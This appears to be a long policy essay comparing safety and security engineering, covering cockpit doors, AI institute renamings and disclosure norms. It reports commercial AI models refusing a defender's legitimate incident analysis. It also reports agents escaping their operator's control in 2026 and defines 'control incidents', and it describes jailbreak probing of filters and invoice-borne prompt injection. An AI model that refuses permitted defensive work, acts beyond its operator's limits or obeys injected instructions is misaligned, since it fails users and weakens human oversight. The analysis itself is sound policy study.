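The hazard analysis at the start of ISO 26262 is much harder to transfer. Steering has a defined function, so engineers can list nearly everything it might do wrong: turn too far, too little, too late, in the wrong direction or not at all. People use a general chatbot to write software, draft contracts and ask about their symptoms, and no comparable list would cover all its possible mistakes. The tables of driving situations have no good equivalent either, because new uses for chatbots appear faster than new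 kinds of road.

Approving a "type" of AI model would also be difficult because the effects of a change can be harder to predict than in a car. A car manufacturer must tell the authority about any change that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity, and engineers can often work out which parts a change will affect. Retraining a model to fix one fault, however, may alter its answers to unrelated questions. The developer might have to repeat many tests after each update, and an approval that took months could be out of date by the time it was granted.

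Feasibility ratings may also become outdated quickly. They count the time and expertise an attack requires as obstacles, which is sensible when an attacker has to learn how a particular car works. But AI agents can work without rest, and thousands of copies can share what they find. An attack that required months of specialist work when engineers rated it could become much easier while the car or AI system is still in use.

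These difficulties are smaller for AI systems with narrow jobs. The agent that pays invoices has one especially dangerous command, which the company can restrict with separate software. The underlying model may be capable of far more, but the restricted product has a defined function, so the methods engineers use for car steering suit it better.

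## Where safety and security requirements conflict

European security rules require airlines to remove boarding stairs and other access aids from some parked aircraft so that intruders can't climb aboard. Each removal brings a vehicle close to the aircraft, and an unnoticed collision could leave it unfit to fly. EASA's *Impact of Security Measures on Safety*, a 2025 study by consultants for the agency, found many small side effects like this. Airlines can usually manage them with a procedure or some training. The locked cockpit door is a harder case, because security requires that people outside can't open it, but they sometimes need to for safety.

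### The Germanwings door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government asked a team of aircraft designers, airlines, pilots and flight attendants how to protect cockpits. The team judged the safety risks of a stronger door to be small compared with the risk of another intrusion, according to the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. International rules soon required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist gunfire, grenade fragments and forced entry.

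The rules did allow for a pilot who fell ill. On the Airbus A320 flown by the German airline Germanwings, a crew member outside the cockpit could type a code that sounded a buzzer, and a pilot could then unlock the door. If nobody responded, the crew member could type an emergency code. The buzzer then sounded for 15 seconds before the door unlocked for five. But a hijacker might learn the emergency code, so a pilot could override it by moving a switch to LOCK. This also disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it as often as necessary.

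On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. About half a minute later the co-pilot, who had a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. He kept the door locked and did not respond to anyone. The cockpit recorder picked up an entry request from the keypad, four calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps ten minutes after it began to descend, killing all 150 people on board.

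BEA found that the rule-makers had assumed the threat would come from outside the cockpit. But pilots had endangered their own aircraft before 2001. In 1999, a relief co-pilot left alone in an EgyptAir cockpit put the aircraft into a dive. The captain returned and tried to pull up, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and 217 people died. So an unlocked door might not have saved the Germanwings passengers, although it would have given the captain a chance.

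The crash is only partly a conflict between safety and security, because the co-pilot acted deliberately. By the intent test he was an attacker, and a door designed to keep attackers out protected him. A Lufthansa flight in 2024 is a clearer example. BAAI's *Single Pilot Operations?*, from Malta's accident investigators, reports that the co-pilot had a seizure while he was alone in the cockpit of an aircraft carrying 205 people. Nobody was flying it for nearly ten minutes. The captain tried several times to get back in before using the emergency code, according to The Express Tribune's *Lufthansa flight left pilotless for 10 minutes* (2025).

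BEA also describes a 2012 JetBlue flight on which the captain became incoherent and left the cockpit. He then tried to enter his code to get back in, and passengers had to restrain him. The table shows how a lock like the one on the Germanwings aircraft would work in each of these situations.

| Person outside | Pilot inside | Should the door open? | Would it open with the emergency code? |
|---|---|---|---|
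| Hijacker who has obtained the code | Healthy | No | No, if the pilot selects LOCK in time |
| Disturbed captain (JetBlue) | Healthy | No | No, if the pilot selects LOCK in time |
| Healthy captain (Lufthansa) | Having a seizure | Yes | Yes, after 15 seconds |
| Healthy captain (Germanwings) | Suicidal | Yes | No, if the pilot keeps selecting LOCK |

In both the JetBlue and Germanwings cases, the captain asks to enter the cockpit and the pilot inside wants to keep him out. The door lock cannot distinguish the two cases, so no setting could be right for both.

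BEA considered several other designs. A fingerprint reader could have admitted the Germanwings captain, but also the JetBlue captain. Moving the reinforced door behind the front toilet would let pilots use the toilet without leaving the protected area, but passengers would lose a toilet. BEA concluded that all the designs it considered either weakened security or added cost with little or no security benefit. It judged attacks during flight to be a greater threat than pilot suicide and did not recommend changing the door. Most of its 11 recommendations concerned pilots' mental health and medical care.

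### Two people in the cockpit

Airlines could instead leave the door unchanged and never leave a pilot alone in the cockpit. At the time of the crash, the United States already required a second crew member, such as a flight attendant, to be in the cockpit when a pilot left (Los Angeles Times, *Q&A*, 2015). Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, did not follow this practice in Europe.

Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. After consulting airlines and others, it relaxed this advice in July 2016, asking each airline to assess the risks and decide for itself. The airline SWISS then announced that it would drop its two-person rule, in a statement republished by 50SkyShades.

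The rule requiring a second person in the cockpit has drawbacks. Cabin crew have less rigorous medical checks than pilots and no psychological assessment, so the second person could be dangerous too. The cabin also temporarily loses a crew member. A second person doesn't guarantee safety either. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people.

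The European Union introduced other measures in 2018, including psychological assessments for pilots, support programmes for crew and tests for alcohol and drugs. In their study for EASA, the consultants considered these measures necessary but incomplete, because someone with no sign of mental illness could still lock the door and take over the aircraft.

In May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two people in the cockpit. Its bulletin *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026) says that experience in countries that require the practice, including the United States, China and Japan, and at European airlines that chose it, has not revealed risks that outweigh the danger of a locked-out pilot. The bulletin gives no figures for either risk. The recommendation isn't binding, and national authorities can accept an alternative that an airline shows to be equally safe.

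EASA first recommended the practice because of a deliberate crash, but its main stated aim in 2026 was to deal with a pilot who becomes incapacitated while alone. A flight attendant in the cockpit can open the door in either case, so it matters less whether the lock can distinguish an incapacitated pilot from a hostile one.

Technology might eventually provide the missing information. The consultants suggest a system that monitors the crew and the aircraft's movements and unlocks the door if something is badly wrong. It might have detected that the Germanwings co-pilot had selected an altitude of 100 feet while the plane was cruising over land. But they warn that such a system could have its own weaknesses. An attacker who could feed it false data might be able to open the door from a passenger seat.

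### Failing open and failing closed

Designers must also decide what a safeguard should do when it breaks. A safeguard that fails open lets everything through, while one that fails closed blocks everything. Locksmiths call an electric lock "fail-safe" if it opens when the power goes off and "fail-secure" if it stays locked. A fire exit should normally open, because being trapped in a fire is worse than a burglary, while a bank vault should stay shut, because an open vault is worse than a delay.

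The Germanwings door would have unlocked if its power had failed. However, designers can't foresee every kind of failure. On an Air India flight in 2013, the cockpit door failed in the locked position and kept a pilot out.

Sometimes a designer can satisfy both safety and security requirements. Rescuers need a car's doors to unlock after a crash, but a thief who could imitate the crash signal would be able to open a parked car. The manufacturer could make the signal unlock the doors only while the car is switched on, as it would be in most serious crashes but few thefts.

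The company whose AI agent pays invoices faces a similar choice about the separate software that checks each payment. If that software crashes, a forged invoice may get through if payments continue, but suppliers have to wait if they stop. Late payments are usually easier to fix than stolen ones, so the check should fail closed, and the finance manager can approve urgent payments by hand.

### Testing a repair or installing it at once

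Safety and security can also conflict over how quickly to fix software. After changing software that people's lives depend on, engineers usually have to retest it and may need a regulator's approval. But attackers can start exploiting a flaw as soon as they learn about it, so security staff want to install the fix immediately.

Suppose a security flaw in a hospital's infusion pumps has just become public, and testing the repair will take 60 days. If the chance of an attack is 0.1% a day, waiting carries a risk of about 6%. If the untested repair has a 2% chance of causing a malfunction as harmful as an attack, the hospital should install it now. But if the daily chance of an attack is only 0.01%, the risk of waiting is about 0.6%, and the hospital should test the repair first. These numbers are invented, and a real hospital would need both a security specialist and a safety engineer to estimate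 them.

If nurses can set the pumps by hand, the hospital could also disconnect them from the network until the tests are complete. Manufacturers can make such conflicts rarer by separating the network software from the software that controls the dose. They can then fix the network software without retesting all of the dose software.

### AI safeguards that refuse defenders

AI developers face a conflict like the one over the cockpit door when the same request is dangerous from one person and useful from another. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried using commercial AI models over the internet. This meant sending them many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

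Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says the AI-assisted analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Fortune (2026) reported that this part of the disclosure attracted even more attention than the attack. According to Fortune, Hugging Face later said it had first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

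Refusing to process attack commands can prevent criminals from misusing a model, which is a safety aim in the broad sense. In this case, the refusals also made it harder for a company to secure its computers. They didn't hold back the attacking agents, because OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' usual safeguards. The programmer Simon Willison called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making it harder to secure software.

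This is good evidence that safeguards can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that they give criminals an advantage. Few criminals can use an AI laboratory's models with the safeguards turned off. Most would have to jailbreak a commercial model or download an unrestricted one, as Hugging Face suspected its attacker had done. Hugging Face also had the skill and equipment to run another model, and it didn't say how much time it lost to the refusals. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

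One reply to the complaint is that trusted-access programmes already existed for defenders, in which an AI company verifies a security specialist's identity and then relaxes some of its restrictions. The identity check provides information that the request doesn't contain, much as a fingerprint reader would for a cockpit door. An attacker could still get around it by stealing a trusted person's account.

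Trusted access also has to be in place before an attack, because a company that has just found an intruder can't wait for somebody to check its application. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to test a downloadable model and have it ready before they need it. Running its own model also kept the stolen credentials referred to in the log on its own computers, which trusted access to a commercial model would not have done. Smaller companies may find it harder to follow Hugging Face's advice, and readers who commented on the disclosure disagreed about how much equipment these companies would need.

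### Whether one team would decide better

A single team responsible for both safety and security might notice these conflicts earlier. Someone who had investigated break-ins could have told the people designing a model's safeguards that investigators need to submit attackers' commands to the model. The consultants' study for EASA gives an example from aviation. Airlines often keep fireproof gloves and hoods in the cockpit, so cabin crew may have to get through a locked door before fighting a fire. A team that considered both fires and hijackers would probably have put a set in the cabin.

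But the American team formed in 2001 already had a mix of expertise, and it considered safety. The rules that followed accounted for an unconscious pilot but not a hostile one. To notice that gap, someone had to ask what a pilot could do with the LOCK switch. A security specialist ought to ask that kind of question about an insider, but putting specialists in one team doesn't ensure that anyone will.

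With separate teams, safety and security each have an advocate. This matters most just after a disaster, when one danger can seem much more urgent than the others. The consultants warn that extensive security training can give staff "tunnel vision". For example, a flight attendant who has just heard about a weapon hidden on an aircraft might search the cabin thoroughly and forget a safety check. A merged team could develop the same bias, and nobody outside it would have the job of objecting.

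There is little evidence about which arrangement works better. In the consultants' survey, 77% of staff disagreed that their current training dealt effectively with conflicts between safety and security. The consultants also found signs of poor coordination in parts of aviation where the rules don't require a formal security management system, and they recommend integrated management systems. But their evidence comes largely from interviews and surveys, which can show what staff find difficult, not whether a merged team would make fewer mistakes.

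EASA's decisions suggest that making one agency responsible for both safety and security is not enough. In 2015 its task force saw no need for further immediate action on cockpit door locks. FlightGlobal reported that the task force expected the recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit to reduce the risk of someone misusing the manual lock, which data from ten European airlines suggested crews used only once in 250,000 flights. A year later, EASA made the two-person practice optional. This removed part of the justification for leaving the locks unchanged, but they stayed as they were. Engineers who accept a risk because of another safeguard need to record that dependence, so that anyone who later wants to relax the safeguard knows to reconsider the risk.

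## What the British and American institutes did after dropping "safety" from their names

Britain opened the first government institute for AI safety in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. By June 2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from the names. Critics of the British change expected the institute to neglect harms that don't involve an attacker. The two institutes' later work gives some evidence of whether they were right.

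Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, while the United States chose "standards and innovation". But the American institute's new remit was also mostly about national security, so both cases help to show whether a security framing narrows an institute's work. The effect could vary by type of harm, and accidents, misalignment and societal harm fared quite differently.

### Kyle's letter to Parliament

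Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at a security conference in Munich on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse.

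The British institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said his department was dealing with those in other ways. The department ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing bias and discrimination, and worked on "AI assurance", which aimed to make sure people across the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly.

The letter also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK government said the team would look for ways to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* also mentioned cybercrime and impersonation scams, and advertised for staff to test what AI agents could do for criminals.

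Kyle was using "security" to include misalignment. His list worried the critics because every risk on it has a perpetrator, but near the end of the letter he cited the 2025 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He said that the country must not ignore these risks.

It is less clear how much work on bias the institute gave up. In a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle said the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on", and that their work "does not centre on" free speech or deciding what counts as bias. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying the institute had focused on security "from the start".

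Both men had a reason to play down the change. But if they were right, the renaming ended Rishi Sunak's 2023 promise more than it ended a research programme. That would still matter to patients at the hospital with the biased diagnostic model, because they could no longer expect the institute to take up the problem later.

### Misalignment in Britain

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about a danger that could arise without an attacker. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI systems could improve faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also told Burnham that "current safety techniques have significant limitations"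 and that there was no reliable evidence they would be good enough for much more capable systems.

Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and took up its concerns. His office, 10 Downing Street, said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the institute would publish details of new international standards for governments to discuss, and would help AI companies with independent evaluation of their models. Burnham wanted other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister was still using the word "safety" for what he wanted the institute to help achieve, although the government had removed it from the institute's name.

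A letter shows what an institute's leaders consider important, but budgets are better evidence of how many staff work on it. The British government's October 2026 budget gave its institute an additional £120 million. The American centre receives about $10 million a year, which WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, so the additional money is worth more than a year's funding. The annual increase will be smaller if the government spreads the money over several years.

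Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving "rogue" agents. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have been an obvious case for the unit if it had existed then and OpenAI had been a British company. The unit has "security" in its name, but it will also deal with AI systems that misbehave without a human attacker.

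Critics can find support in the same budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade association techUK, counts at least £415 million for AI security. Of this, £165 million is for defence against biological threats and £130 million is for two schemes to protect computers. Together these make up 71% of the total, and people who work on them will mostly be thinking about attackers. Some of the institute's £120 million will also pay for research on misuse. The totals show that the institute responsible for studying misalignment has more money than before, but not how much the government spends on misalignment.

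### Persuasion and emotional reliance

The institute also kept studying some effects of AI on ordinary users. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, an institute study published in *Science* in December 2025, found that training language models to be persuasive made them up to 51% more persuasive on political issues but also made them less accurate. A foreign government could exploit this, so the study fits a security remit, but a company that trained its chatbot to please customers might produce a similar effect by accident.

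Other work fits a security remit less easily because it concerns harms that involve no attacker, such as a lonely person coming to depend on a chatbot. In the same month, the institute reported that nearly 10% of British citizens used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. The test covers five languages and both text and speech. A system that claims to be human would help scammers, but it could also mislead people when no scammer is involved. The institute listed this work under "Human Influence", an unusual category to find alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

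The institute probably didn't drop bias simply because bias has no attacker, since emotional reliance usually has none either and the institute continued to study it. Bias and freedom of speech were the subjects most likely to start a political argument. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were not deciding what counted as discrimination and that "they are not politicians". His stated reason for leaving these subjects out was therefore partly about who should make political judgements, and it would apply equally to an institute with "safety" in its name.

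### What happened to the work on bias

Kyle had told Parliament that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would deal with bias. That arrangement lasted 17 months, until July 2026, when Burnham, who had recently become prime minister, abolished the department and divided its work among others.

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from that month, lists where the main parts went. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute. The culture department got online safety and misinformation, and the business department got science and technology.

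The fact sheet does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge, AI assurance or bias in AI systems. This doesn't prove that the programmes ended, because a short summary of a large reorganisation will leave out many small schemes. But anyone who wanted to hold the government to Kyle's promise would first have to find out which of at least four plausible departments was now responsible for it.

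This case shows how easily a body that takes over responsibility for a harm can disappear. A medical regulator is less likely to disappear when a prime minister rearranges departments, because it has its own legal duties.

The government treated unemployment differently. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised £10 million a year to study how AI would change jobs and how the country should prepare. techUK's list includes £23 million for a separate AI Economics Institute. Although job losses have no attacker, the government has given them a specialist institute and a budget. Bias is not among the main items on techUK's list.

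The AI Security Institute benefits from its new position closer to the prime minister. In September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's new AI Taskforce on security. But the position also creates a risk, because the Cabinet Office leads the adoption of AI across the civil service. If the institute found a serious fault in a model that civil servants were about to start using, the same office would have to choose between delaying its use and taking an embarrassing risk.

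### The American remit

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned change and described a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would instead become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

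The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but said the center would make sure AI systems were "secure to our national security standards". He said its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

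The center would also compare American AI systems with those of rival countries and look for backdoors in the rivals' systems. It would defend American companies against foreign regulation it considered unnecessary. Lutnick did not mention discrimination or loss of control over AI systems, or name another body to deal with them. His closest reference to misalignment was to "covert, malicious behavior" in foreign models, which suggests sabotage by a rival government more than a fault in training.

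FedScoop, which covers technology in the American government, nevertheless judged that the center would keep more or less the same main role, testing models and acting as the AI industry's main contact in government. A project with the company Scale AI supports this view. The institute agreed to it in February 2025, before the renaming, and the first result appeared in October 2026.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful product or a dangerous one. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous. This is useful work on misuse, which was part of the institute's remit both before and after the name change.

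In May 2026 the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also dropped "safety" from the name of a group of outside organisations that advised the institute. The AI Safety Institute Consortium became the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reports that the consortium would concentrate on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, which included promoting American technology. NIST said the change was needed to carry out President Trump's AI plan, according to The National (2026).

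### The return of loss of control

American policy on misaligned agents changed after the incidents of 2026. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its third name in 16 months.

Two weeks later, the center joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) in publishing voluntary advice for AI developers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with what the agencies call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits or weaken human oversight.

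The definition excludes agents that are obeying an attacker's hidden instruction. It includes agents that make payments or move machinery without permission, so a control incident does not have to involve a break-in. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The July events would count as both, since OpenAI lost control of its agents and Hugging Face suffered an attack.

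The center's 2025 remit did not mention loss of control, but 16 months later the center was helping to write the government's advice on it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies asked developers to report control incidents and near-misses to the center and the National Security Agency, though developers don't have to comply. By then the renamed consortium also had a group working on monitoring and containing agents.

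Accidents may get similar attention. In May 2026 more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the workshop that covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST is now considering an update to its main guide on responding to computer incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

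The second part would suit the hospital with the faulty diagnostic model, which needs to know how to respond even though nobody has attacked it. But NIST has said only that it might write this part. If it writes only the first part, that would support the critics' claim that security institutions deal with attackers first and leave other harms for later.

It is also doubtful whether the center can do much with its new responsibilities. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the center on top of his existing job. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

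Some people fear this arrangement will let politicians alter or suppress inconvenient findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. Trump has also given the job of coordinating policy to a new Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that choosing Clayton gives the work a strong national security emphasis. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

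### What each country kept, moved or dropped

| Type of harm | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Left to a department that no longer exists | Undecided, though NIST may write guidance on malfunctions |
| Misalignment | Kept, with more money for the institute | Absent from the 2025 remit, then added in October 2026 as voluntary guidance |
| Societal harm | Bias dropped by the institute, job losses given to another body, persuasion and emotional reliance kept | Absent from the 2025 remit, with no other body named |

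So far, the critics have been wrong about misalignment in Britain. The renamed institute warned the prime minister that people might lose control of AI, and nobody in government seems to have told it that this was outside its remit. The critics were right that bias would lose its place in the institute's work. Their fear that the government had no lasting plan for addressing bias also looks justified, although Kyle did have a plan when he wrote his letter.

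The effect of the renaming on work on accidents is harder to judge. Kyle's letter mentions the safe adoption of AI but not ordinary malfunctions, such as a model misreading an invoice or a scan. The institute may never have done much about these, because it was set up to study the most advanced models, and such errors usually depend on how a particular business uses a model. If so, the renaming didn't reduce the institute's work on accidents, but it may have made the institute less likely to start such work.

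### Names and politics

The new names are only one possible cause of these changes. The American institute began under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump, who wanted less regulation regardless of the institute's name. The earlier plan for a "Center for AI Safety and Leadership" suggests that his officials could have given it much the same duties while keeping "safety" in the name. In Britain, one prime minister founded the institute, a second renamed it, and a third moved it and gave it more money.

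The security incidents of 2026 are another cause. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the extra British money with growing concern after incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. The institute would probably have received more money even if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute. Some of the British research on persuasion and emotional reliance may also have begun before February 2025, in which case the institute chose those topics under its old name.

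Both governments dropped "safety", but by the end of 2026 the British institute was advising the prime minister on loss of control and had about eight times the budget of the American one, which had no permanent director. The new names can't explain much of this difference, since "security" should have narrowed the British institute's work more than "standards" narrowed the American institute's. The governments' attitudes are a more likely explanation. Burnham wanted international limits on AI, while Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

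A better test would include institutes that kept "safety" in their names, such as Australia's AI Safety Institute, and would compare how many staff each institute assigned to accidents, misalignment and societal harm before and after 2025. The American center's publications are no longer enough to judge what it researches, because it has stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August 2026. Until the center answers, outsiders can't tell whether it has narrowed its research or only stopped publishing it.

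## Do security's habits of secrecy conflict with safety's need for openness?

Safety usually improves when people share their failures widely, while security often depends on keeping information from attackers. If a pilot reports a confusing warning light, every airline that flies the same aircraft can learn from it. If a guard finds that a cargo gate doesn't lock, the airport will tell as few people as possible until someone fixes it. One worry about merging AI safety with AI security is that secrecy would become the norm, and developers could keep quiet about almost any failure on the grounds that an attacker might learn from it.

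### Openness in computer security

Security specialists are more open than people who worry about this conflict assume. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about how it works except the key. This rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is why Alice and Bob could use a public formula for their message authentication code and keep only *k* secret. If Eve steals the key, they can choose another in minutes, but replacing the method may take years. Publishing a method also lets other specialists look for mistakes in it. The US government chose its standard cipher, AES, through a public competition in which cryptographers tried to break each other's entries.

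Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should build systems that would stay secure if their workings were published, but they don't have to publish everything. Many existing systems would not survive publication. An AI developer's filter for dangerous requests, for example, has no key to change if its design leaks. A criminal with a copy of the filter could privately test thousands of phrasings and then use one that gets through. The developer may therefore be wise to try to keep the filter secret, but shouldn't rely on that secrecy.

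Security's vulnerability databases are public too. The best known, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), dates from 1999. A full entry in the US National Vulnerability Database now includes the affected products under standard names, the type of weakness, and a severity score (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*). The timing of publication matters because an attacker can search the database as easily as a hospital checking the software it uses.

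### How a coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure is the usual way of deciding that timing. Suppose a researcher discovers that an AI agent for paying invoices will obey instructions hidden in an invoice's white space. The process would normally go like this:

1. The researcher writes down how to repeat the attack and sends this privately to the agent's developer, preferably at an address the developer has published for such reports.
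2. The developer's staff acknowledge the report, repeat the attack themselves and judge how serious it is.
3. The two sides agree when to publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's, normally allows 90 days for a fix.
4. If other developers' agents may have the same weakness, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them.
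5. The developer fixes the agent and tells customers about anything they need to install or change.
6. The researcher and the developer publish what they know, often with an entry in a public database.

The secrecy is temporary, and the deadline puts pressure on the developer because the researcher may publish even if the developer does nothing. The researcher also has less reason to wait if criminals are already using the flaw, since the secrecy was meant to keep it from them.

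### What aviation and nuclear experts share

American aviation has separate rules for safety and security information. Since 1976, pilots and other aviation workers have been able to report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before it adds a report to a public database. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

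The rules for "sensitive security information", such as screening procedures and assessments of an airport's weaknesses, are much stricter. Only people who need the information for their work may see it, and the public can't get it through a freedom of information request.

NASA's rules hide who made a mistake so that people will admit to mistakes, while the security rules hide how an attack could work. These aims seldom conflict, because other pilots can learn from a misread altimeter without knowing who misread it. They would conflict if a flight attendant accidentally found a way to open a locked cockpit door from outside. Every airline would need to know, but the method shouldn't go into a public database before the manufacturer has changed the door.

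A rule that permits secrecy also gives officials a way to hide their failures. American law therefore forbids labeling information as sensitive security information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment.

Countries face a similar choice about what to tell each other. Qi and colleagues, citing research by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, report that American officials found nuclear safety techniques easier to share than security techniques. A plan for guarding a weapon could show a thief the gaps in its protection, while a design that prevents an accidental explosion may reveal little about how to steal the weapon.

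Even so, countries do cooperate on nuclear security. China and the United States opened a joint centre for it outside Beijing in about 2016. According to NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk non-profit, strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation, though experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026. Nuclear security didn't become more sensitive during those ten years, so political relations must also affect what governments will share.

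### When nobody can fix the flaw quickly

Coordinated disclosure works best when somebody can fix the flaw before publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that the weaknesses people exploit when they misuse AI are harder to fix, on average, than software flaws, although many will have some remedy. They were responding to a dispute in which both sides borrowed their reasoning from computer security. In 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the delay "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, and one of them criticised OpenAI for delaying several months when security researchers often wait only about a month.

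In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication does less harm if attackers would have discovered the information anyway or can't use it. It does more good if defenders didn't already know the information, if an effective remedy exists, and if the remedy can spread easily. Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically.

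Flaws in door locks are hard to fix once they are made public. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple and completely effective remedy except to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

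Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the locks. In one case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their own systems to evade it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, similarly found that when they removed the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

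They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a "significant fraction of cases". They don't estimate the fraction, and they deliberately leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress. Their argument also applies more to new research than to flaws in products already in use.

The risk of publishing such flaws depends a lot on who controls the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it for every user at once, just as it could update a website. But if many similar jailbreaks still work after each patch, as Williams-King and colleagues reported, a published jailbreak may help attackers even after the company has blocked it. If people have already downloaded the model, the developer can't make them install a safer version.

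An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the hospital's biased diagnostic model misses disease in certain patients, but a doctor who knows can immediately order a second opinion. Waiting 90 days to disclose the flaw while the developer retrains the model would needlessly leave those patients at risk. People can often avoid an accident by changing how they use a system, so publishing a safety flaw may help even when no fix exists.

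### Reporting flaws that are not vulnerabilities

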